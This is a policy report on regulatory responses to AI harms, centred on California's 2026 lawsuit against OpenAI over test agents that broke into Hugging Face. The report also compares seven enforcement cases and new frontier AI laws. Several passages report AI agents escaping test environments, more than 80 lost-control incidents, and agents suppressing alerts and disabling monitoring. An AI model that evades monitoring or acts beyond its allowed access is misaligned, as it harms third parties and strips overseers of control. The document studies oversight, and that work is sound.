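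California legislators were already pressing OpenAI and its rival Anthropic about the risks of autonomous models, as Daily Journal's *California lawmakers press OpenAI, Anthropic on AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) reported on 11 August. Two weeks later, OpenAI asked the state for more regulation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

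Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, quotes him as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He served an investigative subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued 47 days later.

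| | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 states | 21 July 2026 | None; letter of 3 August | None | None | |
| Alabama | 21 July 2026 | August 2026, subpoena announced on the 24th | The same subpoena | None public | |
| California | 21 July 2026 | September 2026, investigation | 30 September 2026, subpoena | None; lawsuit filed 16 November | |

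Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) relays a BBC report that California's suit appears to be the first by a US state over the incident. At least eight states had already sued OpenAI over harm caused by ChatGPT. One of them, Florida, had cited the break-in when it asked a judge to restrict the company's development of new models.

California was better prepared than most states. In February Bonta had told Reuters that his office was setting up an AI accountability programme (*California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026)). The eight lawyers named under him on the complaint all work for his office, whereas Florida hired a private firm to help with its suit. But someone also has to read the records of a test involving hundreds of agents.

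None of these steps required OpenAI to change how it tests models. The company says it has strengthened its safeguards since July. On 25 September it announced a pause in training its most capable models, and it ended the pause on 1 October, the day after Bonta served his subpoena. No state had ordered the pause or had any say in when it ended.

### What the 2025 agreement lets California demand

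California and Delaware have leverage over OpenAI that other states lack because they set conditions when they let it restructure in 2025. California's conditions are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions across that agreement and a similar document from Delaware.

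The concession the group considers most important requires the for-profit company's directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they make decisions about safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The attorneys general can also meet the nonprofit's board twice a year and senior staff four times a year.

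These terms are poorly suited to the break-in. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release, but these agents did their damage before any release. Decisions to run particular tests probably never reach the directors. The state can ask questions at the quarterly meetings, and there had been time for about three by July, but there is no public sign that anyone had told California about earlier escapes. Bonta used an ordinary subpoena to seek documents.

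The concession about shareholders could still become useful to California. The state alleges that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, which is close to what the directors promised not to do. To prove they broke that promise, the state would need records of what the directors discussed and when, and it would have to get them from OpenAI.

### The claims, and the law California left off the front page

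Bonta sued the nonprofit, OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. Unlike Florida, California did not name Altman, but it included 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in the state that lets a plaintiff add people or companies later. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes on its first page.

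| | Public nuisance | Unfair Competition Law |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Civil Code, section 3494 | Business and Professions Code, section 17200 and following |
| What California must show | A substantial and unreasonable interference with something a community shares | A business practice that is unlawful, unfair or likely to deceive the public |
| Its argument | Unsafe testing endangers any computer connected to the internet | OpenAI promised secure test environments and close monitoring, but did not keep those promises |
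| Main remedy | Abatement, an order to remove the danger | Injunction and civil penalties |

The second claim therefore includes deception. California says that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and repeatedly assured the public that it tested its models under controlled conditions. According to Headwaters Wire, the state also alleges that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, which explains how the company handles severe risks.

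California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. The two defendants would together owe $400,000 if it counted one for each of 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million Californians who saw a misleading promise.

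California also has a law for the largest AI developers, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which has applied since January 2026. It requires them to publish a safety framework and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a failure to follow that framework. The complaint's first page does not cite SB 53, but the state could still use it indirectly, because a practice that breaks another law can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

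Bonta's choice of statutes is understandable, even though SB 53 seems to closely match the allegation about monitoring. SB 53 relies mainly on penalties, but he wants a judge to control how OpenAI runs its tests. The older laws also have decades of rulings behind them, while SB 53 has almost none. But if the state wins on the older laws alone, other developers will learn little about what SB 53 requires.

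### What OpenAI handed over

California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that described selected incidents in general terms. It says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reported this as an allegation that OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation.

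If that description is right, California has seen almost nothing that OpenAI's staff wrote to each other, and those records would matter most. The 15 attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve notes that agents had apparently left for future versions of themselves, staff complaints about safeguards, and everything about earlier intrusions. Utah's case against Snap became much stronger once the state could quote engineers' messages about a "reckless" launch.

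OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, published technical and independent reports, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. In the remarks that Boone quoted, he did not mention the redactions.

The two accounts are compatible, because a company can publish long reports and still refuse to hand over the documents behind them. Published reports are useful to researchers, but OpenAI chose what to include in its own, and a subpoena is supposed to remove that choice.

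OpenAI may have had decent reasons for delay and redactions, but they don't explain why it would withhold a basic list of incidents with the sensitive details removed. Forty-seven days is a short time to answer a broad request, and the company was also dealing with Alabama and with a separate subpoena on behalf of 42 states. Messages to other victims may reveal weaknesses those victims have not fixed. With the FBI involved, OpenAI's lawyers would have been careful about anything that might be used in a criminal case.

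OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That number is hard to interpret without descriptions of the incidents, which could range from an agent opening a forbidden web page for a few seconds to one breaking into a government database. Eighty minor lapses that monitors caught at once would be a reasonably good sign. The state needs to know how serious each incident was, how long it lasted and who noticed it, which is roughly the information it says OpenAI refused to provide.

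Even if OpenAI cooperated fully, a subpoena could reach only what the company recorded, which may not include every incident. The 15 attorneys general cited a Reuters report that monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and that the tests produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

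### How a court could compel production

As in other states, California's attorney general has to go to court if a company ignores his subpoena. Under the state's Government Code, a superior court then orders the company to explain why it has not complied. The judge applies a lenient test, much like Tennessee's, and can hold the company in contempt if it still refuses to comply.

Bonta now has a second way to get documents from OpenAI, because a plaintiff in a California civil case can demand them from the other side. The state can make its first demand ten days after it serves the complaint, and OpenAI then has 30 days to respond. If California served the complaint on the day it sued, the first response could be due in the last week of December. OpenAI can object, and the judge decides what it must hand over.

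Judges have stronger tools than any regulator described so far. They can order a company to produce unredacted copies and restrict who reads them, which would address the concern about other victims' security. They can also make the company pay the other side's costs and, if it still disobeys, treat the disputed fact as proved. OpenAI might then face a trial in which the court assumes it ignored warnings before July, which would give it a strong reason to produce the records.

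The disadvantage of California's request is that it is slow, because OpenAI can argue over every category of records, withhold its lawyers' advice, and appeal some orders. The ICO got complete copies of Snap's risk assessment in 17 days because it asked for a known document with a legal deadline, whereas California doesn't know the names or number of the records it is asking for.

### Does nuisance law fit?

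Public nuisance traditionally covers harms such as a blocked road or a factory that fouls a town's air. California's Civil Code defines it broadly enough to include anything harmful to health or property that affects a considerable number of people. The claim doesn't require a purchase, which helps the state because Hugging Face was a bystander and not a deceived customer of OpenAI.

The best precedent for California is *People v. ConAgra* (2017), in which a state appeal court held three companies responsible for lead paint in old houses. The companies had promoted the paint for use inside homes although they knew it was dangerous, and they later settled for $305 million. Bonta similarly argues that OpenAI knew its models behaved unpredictably but removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment.

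But the judges in the lead paint case required proof of actual knowledge, and California's complaint is inconsistent on this point. The state accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models, then says the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. Proof that OpenAI ignored the signs would help the state much more than proof that it missed them. Only internal records can show which happened, so the dispute over the subpoenas may well decide the nuisance claim too.

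OpenAI can also argue that the attack ended in July, hurt a few organisations, and put everyone else on the internet at risk without injuring them. If an unsafe test is a nuisance, careless security at any software company might be one too. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because it feared that nuisance law would have no limits. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called Florida's use of nuisance law against ChatGPT unusual.

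The opioid comparison probably helps California more than it hurts. Doctors, pharmacists and patients all made choices that came between the opioid makers and the harm. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI ran the agents itself, on its own project, and they attacked the victim directly. The count of more than 80 incidents also makes it harder to call the July break-in a single accident, though the state will have to show that at least some of the others were serious.

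### Does consumer law fit?

The deception claim is easier to prove in one respect. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California's attorney general has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that anyone believed a false statement and lost money. He can compare OpenAI's published promises about monitoring with what happened in July, much as Texas compared an advertised error rate with the evidence for it.

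However, the link between the deception and the harm is weak. Very few people chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI isolates its test systems, and OpenAI's promises to customers did not cause the agents to escape. If a judge found only deception, OpenAI could comply by promising less, without changing its testing. SB 53 limits this option for the largest developers because it requires them to publish a framework.

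California's claim that OpenAI's practices are also "unfair" would go further, by letting a judge weigh the danger of the tests against their usefulness. Weighing the two is sensible, but it would leave a judge to set a technical standard, as would Florida's request for independent guardrails. The judge could avoid some of the difficulty by ordering OpenAI to follow its own framework and letting an outside expert check that it does. Such an order would also be easier to defend on appeal than a standard the court had invented.

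OpenAI objects that the state has singled it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab". Bonta had said on 30 September that his office was "looking very closely" at Anthropic as well (Cheng 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but he has sued only OpenAI. The objection is weak as a legal defence, because a state may start with the company whose agents caused the best-documented harm. It is stronger as a point about policy, because an injunction would bind only OpenAI, and its competitors could go on testing as before.

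A more serious problem is that the suit could discourage openness. Much of California's case comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, including the number of lost-control incidents, the report about disabled monitoring, and a later research paper reporting that more capable models were harder to supervise. A competitor's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is dangerous. Bonta would presumably reply that he is suing over the testing and the promises, and that a company would have had a better chance of avoiding court if it had answered his questions. The suit would discourage openness less if California treated full answers as a reason for leniency, but the state has not said whether it would.

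OpenAI has 30 days from service to respond to the complaint, so no formal answer was due before mid-December. It could first try to move the case to federal court, as it did in Florida. California has made that harder by citing only state statutes on the complaint's first page. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Bonta repeated in a 22 November newsletter that OpenAI had put "growth and speed ahead of safety".

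## Speed, information and results compared

In most of the seven cases, a regulator took its first official step within weeks of the problem becoming public. Three cases have since ended, three are still open, and Ireland's dealings with Meta never became a formal case. The only fine was Italy's against OpenAI, which a court annulled.

Several authorities acted on some of the features, so each row covers the authority with the fullest public record. Ofcom represents the national responses to Grok's images, and Texas's settlement with Pieces represents the early state cases. Numbers in brackets are days since the harm became public, and a range means only the month of one date is public.

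| Case | Harm made public | First formal step | First binding step | Final decision | Outcome after appeal | Information sought and received | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 20 March 2023 | 30 March 2023 (10) | Same order (10) | 2 November 2024 (593) | Annulled 18 March 2026 (1,094) | Sought legal basis, DPIA and training methods; got dated documents and OpenAI's own account of training | New notices, opt-outs and age gate; no fine |
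| My AI, UK | March 2023 | 19 May 2023 (49–79) | Same notice | 21 May 2024 (417–447) | No appeal | Sought every version of the DPIA; got them in 17 days | Rewritten DPIA; no order or fine |
| Meta AI training, Ireland | March 2024, as a plan | None; request to pause by 14 June 2024 (75–105) | None | None | | Got Meta's plans and revised documents, unpublished | Eleven-month delay, easier opt-out, more filters |
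| Pieces, Texas | 18 September 2024, with the settlement | Date not public | Settlement, on court approval | Same settlement | No appeal | Not public | Duty to disclose accuracy metrics until 2029; no penalty |
| Grok's images, Ofcom | Around 1 January 2026 | 12 January (11) | Information requests the next week (about 20) | None public | | Got X's first explanation on time; later answers not public | X had already restricted the feature; case open |
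| Grok's images, European Commission | Around 1 January 2026 | 8 January, order to keep documents (7) | Same order (7) | None public | | Ordered X to keep internal documents; what it has read is not public | X had already restricted the feature before proceedings opened; case open |
| Hugging Face break-in, California | 21 July 2026 | September (42–71) | 30 September, subpoena (71) | None; lawsuit 16 November (118) | | Sought details of all incidents; says it got mostly public material | OpenAI changed its own safeguards; case open |

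The Pieces row has no day counts because Texas announced the problem and the solution together. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long Texas took.

### Two intervals, counted from different starting points

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026, and California sued 118 days later, on 16 November. Both dates come from the same story by Boone.

The Commission opened its Grok proceedings on 26 January 2026, 314 days before 6 December 2026.

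These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because California's count starts with the public harm and the Commission's starts with its own paperwork. Counted from around 1 January, when the images became news, the Commission's case is 339 days old. California took 118 days to formally accuse OpenAI, and the Commission has not yet accused X, so California is at least 221 days faster at making a formal accusation. But the Commission was 64 days faster at imposing a binding requirement. It took 7 days to require X to keep its documents, while California took 71 days to bind OpenAI to anything.

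Legal procedure explains much of the contrast. An American attorney general can sue on allegations and demand the evidence afterwards. The Commission has to gather most of its evidence before it sends preliminary findings, because the company can immediately ask to see the file. California has therefore made its accusation sooner, with much less evidence.

The seven-day figure makes the Commission look slightly faster than it was. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), a yearly account of DSA enforcement costs, officials were already preparing the Grok proceedings in the last quarter of 2025, and the risks included "manipulated sexually explicit images". The photo-editing tool appeared only on 29 December, so officials either foresaw the danger or described their autumn work with hindsight in a report dated the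 following March. If they foresaw it, the Commission deserves credit for noticing a problem before the newspapers, which no other regulator in the table did after a product's release, although it still opened the case after the damage was done.

### Quick starts and slow endings

The three fastest first steps, at 7, 10 and 11 days, each followed a burst of headlines. Regulators were much slower when the harm came out gradually, through one family's lawsuit after another. Kentucky sued Character.AI almost 15 months after the first bereaved mother did, and the 42-state subpoena to OpenAI came almost ten months after the Raine family's suit. The speed of a first step may therefore reflect press coverage as much as it reflects the regulator.

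The time cases take to finish is harder to measure, because only Italy and the UK have reached a final decision in a period that can be worked out from public information. Italy took 593 days and the UK about 14 months. Other cases against the same companies suggest that it normally takes years when a company contests the case.

Two cases outside the table ended quickly. Ireland's court case over Grok's training closed 27 days after the application, by the regulator's dating, and the Commission's case over TikTok Lite took 105 days. In both, the company gave in before the regulator had to prove a breach. Proving a breach takes up most of the time in enforcement, and cases that end quickly by skipping that step establish little law.

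### Documents the law requires, and documents it doesn't

Regulators had the least trouble getting documents that a company must write by law, such as the DPIAs that the ICO and the Garante obtained. California says its request for OpenAI's incident records produced little beyond public material, redacted messages and "self-serving blog posts" (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

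There are exceptions on both sides. The ICO also got Snap's daily log of faulty replies, and Utah got engineers' messages about a reckless launch, so regulators can obtain internal records. Ofcom won't say whether it has X's risk assessment, although X had to write one.

A regulator's ability to describe precisely what it wants seems to matter more than whether the law requires the document. The ICO found many of Snap's internal papers because the DPIA linked to them. A required document can lead a regulator to others, and a regulator without one has to rely on the company to say what exists.

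### Changes before orders

In five of the seven rows, the company changed something before any regulator ordered it to change the feature. Snap rewrote its DPIA, Meta paused its training, X restricted image editing (which accounts for two rows), and OpenAI tightened its test environments. The main changes to ChatGPT, by contrast, followed the Garante's block, and DeepSeek's owners changed nothing even after an order.

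This does not prove that orders are unnecessary, because a company that expects one has good reason to move first and choose the terms. X restricted the publicly visible account but left much of the app unchanged, and Snap's rewrite ended its case.

An early change can also leave the people who complained without an answer. In 2024, two Italians complained about a social media company's plan to train its AI on users' public posts. The Garante's annual report, *Relazione annuale 2025* (2026), does not name the company, but the description fits Meta. The complaints went to Ireland, whose regulator proposed in August 2025 to close them because the company had postponed the project and the training described in the complaints had never happened. The Garante closed them that November. By then Meta had been free for months to train under a revised plan, and no authority had ruled on the complainants'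 question.

### Who pays the fines

The table includes only one fine among its seven cases, so it shows little about payment, but the regulators' accounts show more. The ICO issued £33.8 million in data protection fines in 2025/26, of which £18.3 million was still under appeal in July, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). The two largest fines, against Reddit (£14.47 million) and the outsourcing company Capita (£14 million), leave less than £5.5 million for all the others, so one of those two must be under appeal.

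Italy's record on collecting fines is better than its defeat over ChatGPT suggests. The Italian state collected €37.8 million from the Garante's fines in 2025, up from €24.4 million the year before, and about 85% of it was paid without enforcement. The Garante imposed 229 fines in 2025, so most of them must have been small, and a small local company has less reason to hire lawyers for a three-year fight. Ireland mostly fines very large companies, and has collected less than 0.5% of the total. The pattern is therefore that large companies contest large fines, not that fines in general go unpaid, and those large companies are the ones that matter for AI.

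Large platforms also contest small sums. The Commission charges the largest ones a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. Every company paid its 2026 fee on time, a total of €54.8 million. But in March 2026, Meta, TikTok, Google, Amazon, Zalando and the pornography site Stripchat had eleven court cases pending between them over the fees.

### Law, urgency and cooperation

Jurisdiction explains who acted and whether the decision survived better than it explains speed. The Garante moved in ten days because OpenAI had no European office, and its fine did not stand because OpenAI then opened one. Such freedom to act alone is rare. The Garante led only 15 of the 583 cross-border complaints and procedures it handled in 2025. An EU regulation with new procedural rules for such cases will apply from April 2027. It will let authorities settle some complaints without going through the lead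 authority, which should help more with minor complaints than with a contested case about a chatbot.

The plain illegality of some Grok images seems to have sped up the start of enforcement but not its conclusion. Nobody defends sexualised images of children, and authorities on three continents reacted within about two weeks. The later dispute is about whether X assessed and limited the risk as the law requires, which is as technical as any other DSA question. Vergnolle calls the Commission's investigation a stress test for the law. That is fair, though the investigation tests the Commission's ability to prove a breach of a procedural duty, since the illegality of the worst images needs no proof.

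An urgent procedure helps only if the regulator uses it. Ireland's regulator had its emergency power for six years before using it in the Grok case, where it got a promise within days. The Commission can order interim measures under the DSA but never has. The Garante routinely uses temporary limits. It imposed 69 limits or bans on processing in 2025 without using the GDPR's urgency procedure, Article 66. It didn't need Article 66 for DeepSeek, which had no recognised lead authority. Its readiness to act fast would help much less against a company based in Dublin, because Ireland's regulator would lead.

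Snap's cooperation shortened the fact-finding, and OpenAI's slow answers lengthened the ChatGPT case. But cooperation depends partly on whether the regulator controls something the company wants. Meta answered Ireland's questions because it wanted to launch, and OpenAI met Italy's first conditions because it wanted to return. OpenAI had nothing awaiting approval in California and gave the state very little.

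### Staff, money and technical skill

| Authority | Staff | Money | Work the money has to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, DSA | About 138 full-time posts' worth of supervision in 2025 | €46.1 million spent in 2025 | The DSA only |
| Data Protection Commission, Ireland | 295 at the end of 2025 | €29.1 million for 2025 | All Irish data protection, and the lead role for much of Big Tech |
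| Garante, Italy | 182, plus 16 on contract, at the end of 2025 | €48.0 million income in 2025 | All Italian data protection, including 145,846 replies to tip-offs, mostly about automated sales calls |
| ICO, UK | Staff costs of £79.6 million | £106.4 million spent in 2025/26 | Data protection and freedom of information |

The British figures come from the ICO's *Financial Report* (2026), which gives no headcount. The states are the hardest to place in such a table, because an attorney general's budget also covers crime, fraud and defending the state in court. Some have specialist programmes, such as the AI accountability unit California announced in February, but California has not said how many engineers work there. Florida's use of outside lawyers shows that a state can hire legal help for one case, though it is less clear that a state can hire someone able to read the logs of 700 agents.

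A regulator's size does not predict how quickly it first acts. The Garante was quick to block ChatGPT with far fewer staff than the ICO, which took about two months to send Snap its first notice. Staff numbers probably matter more for finishing a case, because people have to review the companies' answers.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has argued that it is badly under-resourced compared with the European Commission. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission sought €10m budget increase to beef up staff numbers* (2025) quotes its claim that the European Commission had 270 staff and €55 million for the DSA alone, while the Irish office had 280 staff and €29.4 million for all its work. The European Commission's own count is much lower, at 138. Both figures can be right, because 138 measures working time on certain supervisory tasks, averaged over a year in which staff were still joining.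 The European Commission spent less than €55 million in 2025, and that figure looks like the budget for the following year.

Slow hiring, rather than a lack of money, kept the Commission's spending below forecast in 2025. *EU Commission ramping up digital platform enforcement* (Kroet, 2025) reported about 81 people in the DSA unit in 2024 and plans for 60 more. The Commission hired 80 in 2025, but later than it had intended, and left €15.7 million of its €58.2 million forecast unspent. By the end of the year it had opened 19 formal proceedings, which is about seven full-time posts for each if staff did nothing else. The same staff also sent more than 80 requests for information and issued seven preliminary findings during the year. Contract staff, who cost about half as much as officials, held two-thirds of the posts. Some cases run for three years, so it is reasonable to worry that these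 staff will leave before their cases end.

The Commission spends a small part of its DSA budget on technical expertise. In 2025 it gave €1 million to its European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, whose scientists help investigators examine recommender systems and other algorithms, and €5 million to the EU's intellectual property office for advice on counterfeits and similar risks. That is an odd ratio for a regulator with an open case about a chatbot. It understates the expertise available, however, because the Commission also spent €3.5 million on nine outside contracts covering subjects such as recommender systems and gender-based violence, and €2.8 million on equipment and software, including forensic tools.

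Ireland's Data Protection Commission has grown by half since the start of 2023, from 196 people to 295. In 2025 it ran recruitment competitions for "regulatory technologists" and began fitting out a laboratory for research and investigations, according to its annual report. A laboratory lets a regulator check a company's demonstration instead of just watching it, but this one came after the commission had handled Meta's plans, LinkedIn's plans and ChatGPT Agent.

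The Garante's AI department received 2 complaints and 6 tip-offs in 2025. Many complaints about chatbots probably went to other departments, but the low number still suggests that a regulator relying on the public to report problems with AI will be slow to learn of them. Small authorities can also test products together. The Garante and its Dutch, Hungarian and Liechtenstein counterparts simultaneously recorded the data that a selection of smart televisions sent out in each country, and compared the results with the manufacturers' answers. Testing whether a chatbot treats a 14-year-old differently would take less equipment.

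Two of these offices also had leadership problems in 2026. Italy's finance police searched the Garante's headquarters on 15 January in an investigation of alleged embezzlement and corruption, according to Prima Pagina News' *Roma* (2026). The allegations can't explain the delay over ChatGPT, because the Garante had decided that case 14 months earlier. In the UK, Information Commissioner John Edwards resigned in June during an independent workplace investigation, according to *The ICO at a turning point* by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues at the law firm Stephenson Harwood. A deputy was filling in while the government replaced the office with a new body run by a board.

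The ICO received 76,743 data protection complaints in 2025/26, almost double the year before, and assessed 27.4% of them within 90 days. It has had to run its Grok investigation, opened in February, alongside this caseload. These delays arose even though the ICO's budget is roughly four times that of Ireland's data protection regulator.

### The case for taking longer

Some of the delay comes from procedures that protect people, including those who run companies. After sending Meta its preliminary findings on scam advertisements on 3 December, the Commission had to let Meta examine the investigation file and reply in writing, and had to consult the board of national regulators (European Commission, 2026). In the three DSA cases that have ended in fines, the decision came 10 to 17 months after the preliminary findings. If the Commission sent X preliminary findings on Grok today and kept to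 that range, it would decide between October 2027 and late April 2028.

A company's right to reply can change a regulator's conclusion, as it did when Snap persuaded the ICO that its "high" risk rating for teenagers was a clerical mistake. Even if that explanation is open to doubt, a regulator should hear it before shutting down a product.

Regulators can also act too fast, as the Garante did when it blocked ChatGPT before asking OpenAI any questions. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warns that American pressure could lead the Commission to go easy on companies, or to resist so hard that it penalises foreign ones unfairly. The paper proposes giving some of the Commission's powers to an independent agency. That might make decisions easier to trust, but the new agency would also have to hire people, which the Commission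 was struggling to do with the money it already had.

These arguments justify delay in punishing companies better than delay in protecting people. If a regulator issues a temporary order with a quick review, the company gets a hearing within weeks and the regulator can withdraw the order if it was a mistake, but nobody can take back several million published images. The arguments also don't justify months in which nothing seems to have happened, like the 140 days between OpenAI's first answers and the Garante's next questions, because such delays do little to help the defendant.

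### Limits of the sample

Seven cases are too few to separate the effects of jurisdiction, illegality, urgent powers, cooperation and staff, which all varied at once. Choosing different cases would also have changed some of the comparisons. If the table included California's letter to xAI instead of Ofcom's investigation, for example, it would show a regulator that acted in about two weeks and then said nothing more for ten months.

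The rows also overlap. Two concern OpenAI directly, and Snap's chatbot runs on OpenAI's models. Two concern the same images on the same platform. Apparent patterns across regulators may therefore partly reflect the habits of a few companies and their lawyers.

Three of the cases are unfinished, so their durations so far are only minimums. Averaging only the finished cases would make regulators look faster than they are, because the hardest cases take longest to finish.

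The most serious problem with this comparison is that it includes only cases where a regulator acted. According to Bishop and colleagues, the ICO formally investigated 2% of the data breach reports it handled in 2025/26, closed 91% with informal advice and took no action on 7%. Many of those reports were probably trivial, but the figures give an idea of how unusual a formal case is. A chatbot that harmed people without attracting a journalist or a lawsuit would not appear here, so the response times leave out harms to which regulators never responded.

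## New powers over frontier developers, and whether they close the gaps

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developers of general-purpose AI models, test the models, restrict their sale and fine the developers. California has had a law for frontier developers since January, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. These laws address several weaknesses that the seven cases exposed, but regulators have hardly used them. The Commission has sent written questions, and California's incident-reporting rules did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. Much of what the public knows about developers' internal tests still comes from the companies or from evaluators they invited.

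### From chatbots to frontier systems

Enforcement of the new frontier laws will involve many of the same regulators, companies and courts as the cases over AI features. The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act's rules on models, and California's attorney general enforces both consumer law and the state's frontier law. OpenAI, which has faced regulators over ChatGPT in Italy, Ireland and Florida, must also obey the new laws. A developer that contests an AI Act fine will go to the EU's General Court, where X is already contesting its DSA fine. There is little reason to expect lawyers to hand over documents more readily, or judges to rule much faster, in a case about a frontier system.

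The cases are most useful as evidence of how regulators obtain facts. Snap at first sent the ICO redacted copies of its risk assessment, and three years later, according to California, OpenAI sent the state redacted messages. The companies, regulators and laws were different in each case, so incomplete first answers are probably normal.

The cases are a much weaker guide to whether a regulator would notice a frontier problem. Anyone on X could see Grok's pictures, but an agent that misbehaves during a test may leave traces only in the developer's logs. OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Even a regulator that responds to headlines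 within ten days would have learned of the break-in just as late.

The cases also don't show whether regulators could understand a frontier system, because the regulators rarely had to. They read DPIAs, compared dates and asked companies how their models worked. No regulator in the seven cases has published results from its own tests of a model. Overseeing a frontier system requires people who can design tests of whether it can break into a hospital's network or evade monitoring.

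Remedies are also harder to check than they were in Italy, where any user could see whether ChatGPT had an age gate. Nobody outside OpenAI can see whether the company monitors a training run.

Frontier developers are easier to supervise in one respect. Few companies can afford to train a frontier system, so an office can identify all of them and question them before anything goes wrong, which the ICO can't do for every business in Britain.

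### The Commission's powers under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on models apply to models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must also reduce the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year.

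It can now proceed in steps:

- Under Article 91 it can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.
- Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can hire independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.
- Under Article 93 it can tell the developer to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
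- Under Article 101 it can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing access or giving misleading answers can also lead to a fine.

The maximum is about 11 days of revenue, half as much as under the DSA.

Article 92 fills the largest gap in the cases by letting the Commission test a model itself. The ICO judged Snap's safeguards for teenagers from Snap's own description, and the Garante relied on OpenAI's account of its training. However, the unit responsible had only 36 staff when the powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Remedies under Article 93 can also apply to the model itself, while most remedies in the cases changed notices, settings or paperwork.

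The Commission has used the first of these powers. On 24 August, 22 days after the powers took effect, its AI Office sent model developers their first formal requests for information. Developers in the stricter group received extra questions about their additional duties. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such developers, says the requests are less simple than their title, "Simple request for information" (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). He found supervision before August very cooperative. The Commission has not announced any model evaluation, corrective measure or fine under these powers.

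The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and for whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing. The whistleblower channel may be the most useful for noticing problems, because an employee who sees an agent escape can tell the office before any victim finds out. This works only if the employee trusts the channel and the office reads the message in time.

The extent of these powers before release is less clear. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release. But Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission took the view that the duties on the most advanced models apply throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. A developer could ask the EU's courts to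 decide which reading is right.

One of the two models involved in the break-in was unreleased, so an order to withdraw it from the market would have had no effect. An order to test it more safely would have helped, but a developer would probably challenge that kind of order first.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. They may black out trade secrets in what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years, so an attorney general has a specific document to subpoena.

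The published framework would help states act against companies that otherwise make only vague promises about safety. If it commits a developer to a particular kind of monitoring, the state can compare the developer's records with that commitment.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority. But the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

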